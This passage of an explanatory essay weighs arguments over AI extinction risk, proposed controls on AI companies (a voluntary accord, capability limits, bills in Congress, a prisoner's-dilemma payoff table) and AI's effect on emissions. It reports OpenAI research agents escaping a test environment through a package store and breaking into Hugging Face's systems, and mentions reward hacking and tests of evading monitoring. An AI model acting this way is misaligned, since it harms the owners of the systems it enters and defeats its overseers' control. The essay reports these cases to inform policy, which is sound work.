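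Slow adoption by customers does not slow the companies that build AI. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so caution among customers such as hospitals could not have stopped them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that ordinary security would probably have stopped those agents, but OpenAI did not apply it in time.

### What it would take to kill everyone

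Another objection is that, even if AI becomes extremely capable, it is unclear how it would kill everyone. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, says he has never seen a sophisticated answer. He argues that even a superintelligent machine that wanted to take over and could not be unplugged would have to win a war against the whole human species. He thinks people who predict this know very little about war and underestimate humanity. However, Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes him as finding Coxon's account of the AI companies plausible and disturbing, though exaggerated about what AI will do soon.

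Killing everyone is much harder than destroying civilisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people are spread across the world and that some depend far less than others on electricity, trade and government. A process that wrecked the world's institutions would need another way to reach the survivors. Hamiel cites a report in which RAND, an American research organisation, could not show in any of its scenarios that AI would definitely create an extinction threat, but could not rule it out either. He advises readers to ask anyone who predicts extinction how it would happen, and he describes the answer that a powerful enough AI would "figure it out" as magic.

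This is a good reason to doubt that everyone will be dead by 2030. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a permanent loss of control, which some people would survive. Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September, expects that building superintelligence without better alignment would lead to such a loss. He wrote that "most people could die" if it happened, which is a weaker claim than that everyone would. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe would not require a war.

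The lack of a detailed account of how a catastrophe would happen does not prove much either. OpenAI's staff did not foresee that their agents would use a store of software packages to reach the internet, even though they had built the test environment. People may be equally bad at predicting how a more capable system would act. This weakens Marcus's argument, but it does not supply the missing explanation or show that a catastrophe is likely.

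Some critics also say that today's systems lack abilities a takeover would require. A commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that language models cannot learn and plan as a general intelligence would need to. That claim is now harder to defend, because in July agents built on language models shared discoveries, divided up work and changed their methods over several days.

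Hamiel's claim that there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement has held up better. AI does a growing share of the work at Anthropic, but people still direct its development. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that AI's remarkable results in mathematics do not by themselves show that general intelligence has begun to accelerate on its own. Researchers in the Cybernews poll disagreed about what AI can already do. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26.2% thought that AI could already improve itself recursively, while 52.4% thought that human-level general AI still needed a fundamental breakthrough.

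### Who profits and who counts as an expert

Ball thinks arguing over probabilities concedes too much, because the AI industry has already decided how people discuss the subject. He accuses it of promoting a myth of brilliant men who create things nobody else can understand. Journalists then assume that the people who build AI must know best whether it will kill everyone. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". A forecast of extinction depends on epidemics, war and how governments behave in an emergency, and training a language model does not make someone an authority on any of these.

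AI companies may also profit from fear of their products. Hamiel calls this the "human extinction humble brag", because claiming that a product could wipe out humanity implies that it is very powerful, which appeals to investors. Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, notes that the September warnings came as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Marcus believes that a decade of such warnings has mainly made those companies richer. LeCun thinks the biggest danger is that a few of these companies will control AI and, through it, most of the information that people see.

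The commercial explanation fits some of the people giving warnings better than others. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Coxon gave up valuable shares when he left. Marcus himself thinks there is good reason to believe at least some of the companies are sincere, and finds it terrifying that they carry on anyway.

Bender's criticism is harder to answer because it applies to sincere people too. The 2022 tournament partly tests it, because the participants also included specialists in other threats to humanity, such as nuclear war and disease. Mandel reports that these specialists' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, compared with 3% for the AI experts. The superforecasters, who were generalists, gave much lower estimates. Asking a wider range of people therefore lowers the estimate, but not to zero. The specialists had all chosen to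 study threats to humanity, so they may have been more inclined than other scientists to take one seriously.

### Stories that distort judgement

Agar and Vilaça (2025) argue in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* that we worry too much about hostile AI because many people first met the idea in films. They apply the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charisma to threats. Weber used it for leaders whom people treat as having almost supernatural powers. Skynet, the AI that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, has a great deal of charisma, while climate change has very little. Conservationists face a similar problem, because the public cares more about Siberian tigers than about the endangered sandy blind mole-rat.

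Agar and Vilaça distinguish between intrinsic and extrinsic reasons for worrying more about a threat. An intrinsic reason is new evidence about the threat itself, while an extrinsic reason is anything else that makes us more afraid, such as a well-acted film. The television series *The Last of Us* frightened viewers with a fungus that turns people into monsters, but gave no evidence that such a fungus could infect humans. A paper reporting infections in mice would have been an intrinsic reason to worry.

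Overestimating the danger from AI could do harm because attention is limited. The psychologist Elke Weber says people have a "finite pool of worry", so more fear of an AI catastrophe may leave less for climate change or the next pandemic. Agar and Vilaça compare this to buying holiday insurance. A traveller who has just watched a film about kidnapping may pay for a team of mercenaries to rescue her, though she is far more likely to lose her luggage. They recommend considering a much wider range of possible disasters before deciding which to worry about.

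They explain how people could worry too much, but do not try to show that people do. They accept that superintelligence is possible and deliberately offer no estimate of its likelihood. Charisma can also make people worry too little, since a danger that sounds like a film plot is easy to laugh off.

Some intrinsic evidence has also appeared since they wrote. To show how far language models were from Skynet, they pointed out that nobody had posted America's nuclear launch codes on Reddit, where a model might have read them during training. But OpenAI's agents got Hugging Face's passwords by breaking in, without needing to have seen them in training. Launch codes are far better protected, so this is still far from an AI starting a nuclear war, but a model's training data is no longer a good guide to what it can find out.

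David Thorstad, whose doubts about power-seeking AI appear earlier, thinks scholars exaggerate too. In a series of posts called *Exaggerating the Risks*, he compares published estimates of several existential risks with the evidence behind them. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change within a century at one in a thousand. Thorstad argues that the science Ord discusses gives little support for a number that high. He also thinks people defend very surprising claims about AI with much less evidence than such claims need.

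That is a reasonable standard, and few of the estimates in this section would meet it. But it also applies to low estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% needs evidence too, because they are claiming to be almost certain about how an unfamiliar technology will develop.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

More evidence will help only if the two sides disagree about questions it can help answer. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, most of the basic disagreements about existential risk concerned cause and effect or the future. Statements about present facts made up about 39% of the premises but only 19% of the basic disagreements. The speakers mostly agreed about what AI is like today but drew different conclusions from it.

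The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no room for people. Optimists most often argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, a point made by 10 speakers. Progress in AI could prove the optimists wrong within a few years, but the pessimists would not necessarily be right, because a superintelligence might turn out to be harmless.

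Values matter more in other disputes about AI. Koçak and colleagues found that about a third of the disagreements about AI companions concerned values, although they compared far fewer speakers. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman, for example, thinks human company is better than a chatbot's, though he does not deny that a chatbot can make people less lonely. More data on loneliness would not change his view.

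Even disagreements about facts and forecasts can be hard to resolve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Koçak and colleagues note that months of discussion did little to bring the two groups closer. Some of the difference may be about timing. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years.

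People who agree on the probability of a catastrophe could still disagree about what to do. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 34% of researchers said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, and 34% if it developed more slowly. Part of that split may come from differences in values, such as how people weigh a cure for a disease against a small chance of losing everything.

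### A small chance of an enormous loss

*The basic argument for AI safety* holds that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive would justify urgent precautions. The usual way to support this is to calculate the expected number of deaths, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. For a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people, this gives

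0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000

That is roughly the number of people who died in the Second World War. The figure is an average, not a prediction. If the same gamble could be repeated 100 times, everyone would die in one case and no one would die in the other 99.

Benthall uses a slightly fuller formula, in which risk is the probability of a hazard, times the exposure to it, times the vulnerability of whatever is exposed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI-designed disease reaches everyone and kills one person in ten. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 × 8 billion × 0.1, again 80 million. Yet humanity could recover from the disease but not from extinction. People who think extinction is much worse usually have future generations in mind.

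Counting future generations can give enormous value to even a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe. Suppose 10 million billion people could live in the future. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving them would then be worth 10 million lives, more than almost any charity could hope to save. By this reasoning, anyone could invent a threat, give it a tiny probability and demand money to prevent it. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Agar and Vilaça give the example of an alien battle fleet that arrives in 2030, hidden from our sensors, which is unlikely but breaks no known law of physics.

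Thorstad has another objection to counting the distant future. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive for four more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk but none of the later risk would raise that average to five. However large the constant risk is, making one century safe adds only one century. People would have to keep the risk very low for a very long time to gain a vast future.

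The case for taking AI risk seriously does not depend on counting future generations. If only people alive today count, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction amounts to about eight expected deaths, so a Pascal's mugger could justify only a small demand. The probabilities that people actually dispute are much larger.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths among people alive today |
|---|---|
| 3% (AI experts in 2022, by 2100) | 240 million |
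| 1% (the example above) | 80 million |
| 0.38% (superforecasters in 2022, by 2100) | 30 million |
| One in a million | 8,000 |

The estimates could still be made up, and multiplying a made-up number by 8 billion does not make it more reliable. Mandel warns that when uncertainty is this deep, people can calculate expected values with only low confidence, or none.

One way around this is to ask how much a precaution would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. Suppose that slowing AI down for a year would delay new medicines, and a million people would die as a result. Counting only lives, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000. People could make this comparison without deciding whether the total risk was 1% or 10%, but they would need a good reason to think that the delay would reduce it at all. Mandel adds that too much caution could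 hold back a technology that humanity needs to survive some other threat.

The institute's 2026 forecasts come closest to addressing this question. Experts gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 10% chance if progress was rapid and a 2% chance if it was slow. Many explained that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt. But the experts were comparing a future with extremely capable AI to one without it. A deliberate pause might only postpone the more dangerous future, and its value would then depend on what people did with the extra time.

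## How control could be imposed on the companies that build AI

Extra time for safety work helps only if AI companies take it. Many people who fear a catastrophe doubt that the companies will do so voluntarily, even if their leaders are sincere. A company that slows down bears the whole loss itself but shares the benefit with everyone else.

OpenAI described this problem after it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that the company did not know whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Anthropic's share prospectus, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

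### Why each company has a reason to rush

Suppose companies A and B are building similar models. Each can wait until it has finished its safety work, or rush. If both wait or both rush, each earns 5. If only one rushes, it takes business worth 4 from the other. But each company that rushes creates a risk of disaster, and that risk costs A and B 3 each. The numbers are invented and could stand for billions of dollars.

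| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −2, B gets 6 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 6, B gets −2 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 1 if it rushes. A gets 6 instead of 5 if B waits, and −1 instead of −2 if B rushes. B faces the same choice, so both rush and get −1 each, although both would have got 5 by waiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out the harm the disaster would do to people who own no part of either company.

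A penalty greater than 1 would make waiting the better choice if every company that rushed were caught. If inspectors caught only half of them, the penalty would have to be more than 2, and if they caught one in ten, more than 10.

Verification without penalties can help only if the companies choose repeatedly. If they choose once, A gains by rushing even when it is certain that B is waiting. Suppose instead that they choose every month, and each promises to wait as long as the other does. If A breaks its promise, it gets 6 instead of 5 that month. But B then rushes too, and A gets −1 instead of 5 every month after that. This deters A only if B finds out quickly and A cannot gain a decisive lead in the meantime.

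The dilemma arises when the risk of rushing is small enough for a company to accept but large enough to leave everyone worse off if all the companies accept it. A company that would lose more than 4 by rushing would wait even without a rule, and if rushing were harmless, no rule would be needed.

Real companies may also benefit from being careful. Amodei says that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some people choose to work there because of it, and other companies then become more interested in the practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but points out that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to race too.

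### Which measures exist

The table lists the main measures in the order of this section, from weakest to strongest, with their status in early December 2026.

| Measure | What triggers it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promises (White House accord, Paris Call) | Nothing in particular; they apply continuously | In effect, with no legal force |
| Shared limits on capability | A model reaches an agreed threshold | OpenAI's proposal |
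| Government testing before release | A company is about to release a leading model | In operation, officially voluntary |
| Government power to block models | A model fails a test or looks too dangerous | Three proposals in Congress |
| Ban on superintelligence | A system meets the legal definition | One bill in Congress |

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) explains. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) mentions that California, New York and Illinois have their own safety laws for the most advanced models.

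### Voluntary promises

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee makes sure the company fixes any problems.

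Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police each other, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). But the accord contains no penalties, and *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) notes that it leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply.

The accord at first had no deadlines either. On December 3 the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors still have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore hire its auditors on time and not have a completed audit for years.

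AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the accord changes little, because the companies that build leading models already have safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. This may underrate the accord, which gives employees, journalists and Congress a public promise to hold the companies to. The accord also allows for the four steps to be made law later, according to a line quoted by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

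Auditors can also check only what a company lets them see, and publish only what it allows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers move faster. The same problem would affect any agreement between rivals. Company B needs to know enough about Company A's work to be sure that A is waiting, but A does not want to show B how to catch up.

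Governments have also sought international promises. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

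A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if its rivals did not. The payoff table shows why a company might do this, since A loses by waiting if B is rushing anyway. But a promise to be careful matters most when keeping it puts the company at a disadvantage. Critics cited the change in a statement that the Center for AI Safety organised in November. They called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 names within a week.

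Anthropic has since slowed down a little on its own. On November 30 Amodei wrote that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model to help build more capable ones, except in safety and security research. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work. But it still believes Anthropic postponed something, because the prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could have legal consequences.

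### Agreed limits on capability

On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a stronger arrangement in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. They think people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand it. Aguirre makes a similar argument.

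OpenAI suggests using perplexity together with other tests to set the limits. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If a model always gave the correct next word a one-in-four chance, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, which they call the loss.

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for using perplexity as a measure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be. But developers measure loss after the first stage of training. In the later stage, reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and the developer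 rewards success. This can make the model much more capable without changing the loss measured earlier.

Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on an index that combines many tests of ability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on his reply to OpenAI, gives the figures.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
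| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule barring models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also fears that companies would manipulate the measure, or rely more on reinforcement learning to get around the limit. More reinforcement learning could be dangerous, because badly designed rewards can teach models to cheat, as OpenAI found after the Hugging Face incident.

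A limit on computing power would also have gaps. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, so a rule that applied only above that figure would have missed them. He would instead combine several measures, including tests of a model's abilities after all its training, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and outside auditors based at the company.

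These are good reasons not to rely on loss alone, and OpenAI does not propose to do so. The larger gap is enforcement. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Without these details, the agreement would depend on companies quickly catching one another's violations, as in the version of the game where A and B choose every month.

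### Approval before release

The US government already tests some models before the public can use them. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Taking part is voluntary, and neither side has to publish the results or confirm that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

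In practice the companies may have little choice. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) reports that by July the administration was dictating which companies could access new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. But the administration has not published its framework, so outsiders cannot tell which models it covers.

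Three proposals in Congress would put such a system into law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require tests of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who does the testing and how much the government can demand:

- The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to test models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
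- The MONITOR Act also relies on independent organisations, but no company could release an advanced model without approval.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make models meet government standards. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the government could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI development. In the payoff table, a ban would stop both companies from rushing, so the government would not have to wait to see whose model turned out to be dangerous.

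Approval before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI was not planning to release the main model involved. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to covering such cases, because its evaluators would also test models before companies used them internally, but OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test. To cover such cases, a regulator would also need rules for how companies train and test models.

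Liability could reach those earlier stages, since a company that expected to pay for any damage would have a reason to secure its tests. Liability works like the fine in the payoff table. But no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed a large part of humanity, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Amodei supports existing liability rules but thinks they are not enough without regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees.

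Another weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. The period in which Amodei fears a huge attack by AI agents ends ten months earlier, in September 2027.

The government would also need people who could do the work. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. One director lasted a few days and the next a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since.

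### A pause or a ban

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban companies from developing or using superintelligent AI. The magazine Reason reported in November that the bill would also cover systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

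If a ban stopped companies from selling superintelligence, none would gain by building it first, provided that the government could detect secret attempts. A ban would also avoid some arguments about how much safety is enough, but regulators would still have to decide what counts as superintelligence.

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes a summary of the bill, whose definition covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". This is a much lower threshold than far exceeding the best humans at nearly everything. Today's models already outperform most people at many intellectual tasks but still fail at some easy ones, so a court would have to decide which people to compare them with, and on which tasks.

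In November Casar said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the next Congress. Inspectors could at least ask who is designing the next model. But a company might have one employee approve thousands of decisions that AI had already made, so the law would have to define how much human involvement is enough.

Amodei opposes a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might overtake the democracies. Mowshowitz replies that this is an argument against a unilateral pause. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban partly because a national one would leave everybody else free to continue.

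### What imposed control could cost

Rules that slow AI down may also delay its benefits. OpenAI points out that AI is already speeding up scientific discovery and helping people find treatments for disease. However, most of these proposals would leave existing models in use and let companies release new ones that passed the tests. Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to develop the next one, which would delay AI far less than a permanent ban. The benefits of AI are therefore a stronger argument against the ban than against the milder measures.

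The White House's main concern is China. If the United States slows down and China does not, the less careful country may end up with the most powerful AI. The payoff table applies to countries too, but there is no world government to fine them. Amodei answers that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China down in other ways. He supports three bills to tighten controls on advanced chips.

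Export controls may not keep American chips out of China. In December members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, about allegations that Nvidia chips had reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang told them he had not known. If the United States cannot keep its chips out of China, its lead will be smaller than Amodei hopes, and it will have less time to be careful. An agreement with China would then be more valuable, but it would not be any easier to reach.

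No law can recall a model once it has been released for anyone to download. Rules on new models could still help if, as Hubinger thinks, the main danger comes from systems much more capable than today's. But those rules would delay the danger only until unregulated developers caught up.

Rules that covered every developer could favor large companies. AI Central argues that large AI companies can easily afford safety teams and audits, while small companies and people who publish free models cannot. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, has called the big companies' safety campaign a way to lock out competitors. One solution is to exempt small companies. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a June draft, a forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, that applied its main duties only to developers with at least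 $500 million in annual revenue. This protects competition but would also exempt a small company that built a dangerous model.

Big companies could also weaken the rules while appearing to support them. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Since then, Amodei has asked for public agencies or licensed testers to be able to block both training and release. The contrast between the draft and his request is a good reason to judge companies by the text of the bills they promote.

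Whoever has the power to stop an AI company could use it to reward friends or silence critics. There are already signs of this problem. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1. Officials said they wanted to secure American systems first, which is plausible, but as a result one of the few experienced independent testers could not examine the model.

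The American testing centre has also stopped publishing some of its safety reports. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre to report to it informally. Critics fear that politicians could change or suppress the centre's findings, while others hope that closer ties to the White House will bring the centre more influence and money.

This is a strong argument against secret or unlimited powers, but not against all government control of the companies. If nobody else can stop the companies, a few executives will decide what risks everyone must take. The government already exercises much of this power under rules the public cannot read. A law could require it to publish its standards and give companies a right to appeal. The three congressional proposals, as currently written, would also let states pass stronger laws, so a president friendly with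 the industry could not remove every safeguard.

The rules might also address a danger that never appears. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, expect familiar precautions to be enough. But rules on secure testing and incident reporting would be useful even if superintelligence turned out to be impossible, because AI agents have already broken into other organisations' systems. Stronger limits could depend on evidence of danger, such as a model's ability to evade monitoring. Mistakes would then do less harm, although the tests would have to detect the danger in time. A permanent ban would not depend on such evidence, so people would lose the benefits of superintelligence even if it would have been harmless.

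## Whether climate change can be left to AI

People who want AI to advance quickly often name climate change as a problem it could solve. In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that progress would be incremental but that "astounding triumphs" would eventually become commonplace. His examples, as quoted by Capital Brief, were "fixing the climate, establishing a space colony, and the discovery of all of physics".

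A month later, an interviewer asked Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, whether the world could meet AI's energy demand and still keep to its climate goals. According to ITPro, Schmidt replied that the world would miss the goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it", and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". Marcus points out in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change* that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies.

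Such remarks can support the claim that AI will help to cut emissions, or the stronger claim that AI will solve climate change, so people can put off cutting emissions themselves. Brandt and Lesser (2023), executives at Google and the Boston Consulting Group, argued for policies that would let AI help to cut emissions. Neither Altman nor Schmidt said in these remarks that governments should stop cutting emissions, but anyone who leaves climate change to AI is relying on the stronger claim. The weaker claim is true if AI prevents more emissions than it causes, while the stronger one requires AI's reductions to be large enough, and come soon enough, to make up for the cuts that people put off.

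### How AI could cut emissions

Grid operators have to match electricity supply to demand at every moment. Because they can't be sure how hard the wind will blow tomorrow, they keep other power stations on standby. AI can forecast wind, sunshine and demand more accurately, so the grid needs less backup. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Google DeepMind suggesting that AI forecasting could make wind energy 20% more valuable.

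AI can also speed up research. Google DeepMind's GNoME program predicted more than 2 million new crystal structures, some of which might lead to better batteries or solar panels. Before a predicted crystal can become a product, chemists still have to make and test it, and a company has to build a factory.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, lists several of the less glamorous uses in *AI and climate change*. Using AI to control a building's heating and cooling can save about 10% of the energy those systems use, and using it to improve routes and driving can save 5% to 10% of a vehicle's fuel. AI can also find leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, in satellite data. Some forecasting tools reduce the harm from climate change without reducing emissions. For example, Google's Flood Hub predicts floods up to five days ahead in more than 80 countries.

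In nearly all these cases AI is a tool or an adviser, and people decide what to do with its results.

### How much AI could save

The IEA estimated in 2025 that existing AI applications could cut CO2 emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, about 4% of what the world emitted from burning fuel in 2024. The estimate leaves out any breakthroughs that AI might bring, so it could be too low. But it also assumes that companies and households adopt the applications widely, and the IEA sees "no momentum" that would ensure this. It warns that the effect could be marginal even in 2035 without the necessary data, equipment and skills.

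Stern and colleagues give a much higher figure, 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. They count all greenhouse gases, converted into the equivalent amount of CO2, and include some products that AI has yet to improve.

| Sector | What AI does in the estimate | Saving in 2035 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Gets up to 20% more output from solar and wind plants | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Makes substitutes tastier and, in the high estimate, as cheap as the originals | 0.9–3.0 |
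| Cars and other light vehicles | Helps people share vehicles, and makes electric ones cheaper and easier to charge | 0.5–0.6 |

To estimate how quickly people would switch to a new product, Stern and colleagues rated how affordable, attractive and easy to get it would be in 2035, with and without AI. They used the history of similar products to turn these ratings into market shares. The result therefore depends on their judgement of how much AI would improve each rating. Most of the difference between their low and high totals comes from food. In the high estimate, substitutes make up 27% to 50% of the meat and dairy market, compared with 8% to 14% without AI. Outsiders cannot easily check the calculation because the data are not public.

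Their estimate also gives little support for waiting. They measure AI's savings against a future based on governments' announced climate pledges, so the savings come on top of political action. Even then, AI would close only 36% of the gap between that future and the much steeper cuts they compare it with.

### What AI uses

Data centres, which house the computers that run AI and other online services, used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects this to reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities causing about three quarters of the increase. The 2030 total would be roughly 3% of the world's electricity.

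Much of the extra power will come from fossil fuels. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a Turkish report on the same projections, says that by 2030 gas will supply about 60% of the electricity for American data centres, and coal about half of that for China's AI data centres. The IEA expects emissions from the world's data centres to rise 70% by then.

These emissions are still a small share of the total. The IEA projects in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that they will reach around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about a quarter of what it thinks AI could save. Stern and colleagues estimate a larger increase of 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes, which is still well below their estimate of the savings. The first claim, that AI can help more than it harms, is therefore plausible. The main uncertainty is whether people will use AI in the ways that save energy. Eco-Business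 reports in *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* that, so far, data centres are being built much faster than energy companies are adopting AI tools.

Savings can also shrink when efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. If AI cuts the fuel a car needs per kilometre by 10%, but people then drive 12% more, they burn 0.9 × 1.12 = 1.008 times as much fuel as before. The IEA fears a similar effect if driverless cars draw passengers away from buses and trains.

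AI's own energy use is an example. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold each year, but AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. More people were using AI, and newer uses such as video generation and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

The same could happen across the whole economy. The IEA estimates that proven uses of AI could save about 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035. It also estimates that economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1% to 4% in that year, so the growth might cancel out the savings. In the IEA's analysis, however, government policy and energy technology affect demand much more than this extra growth does.

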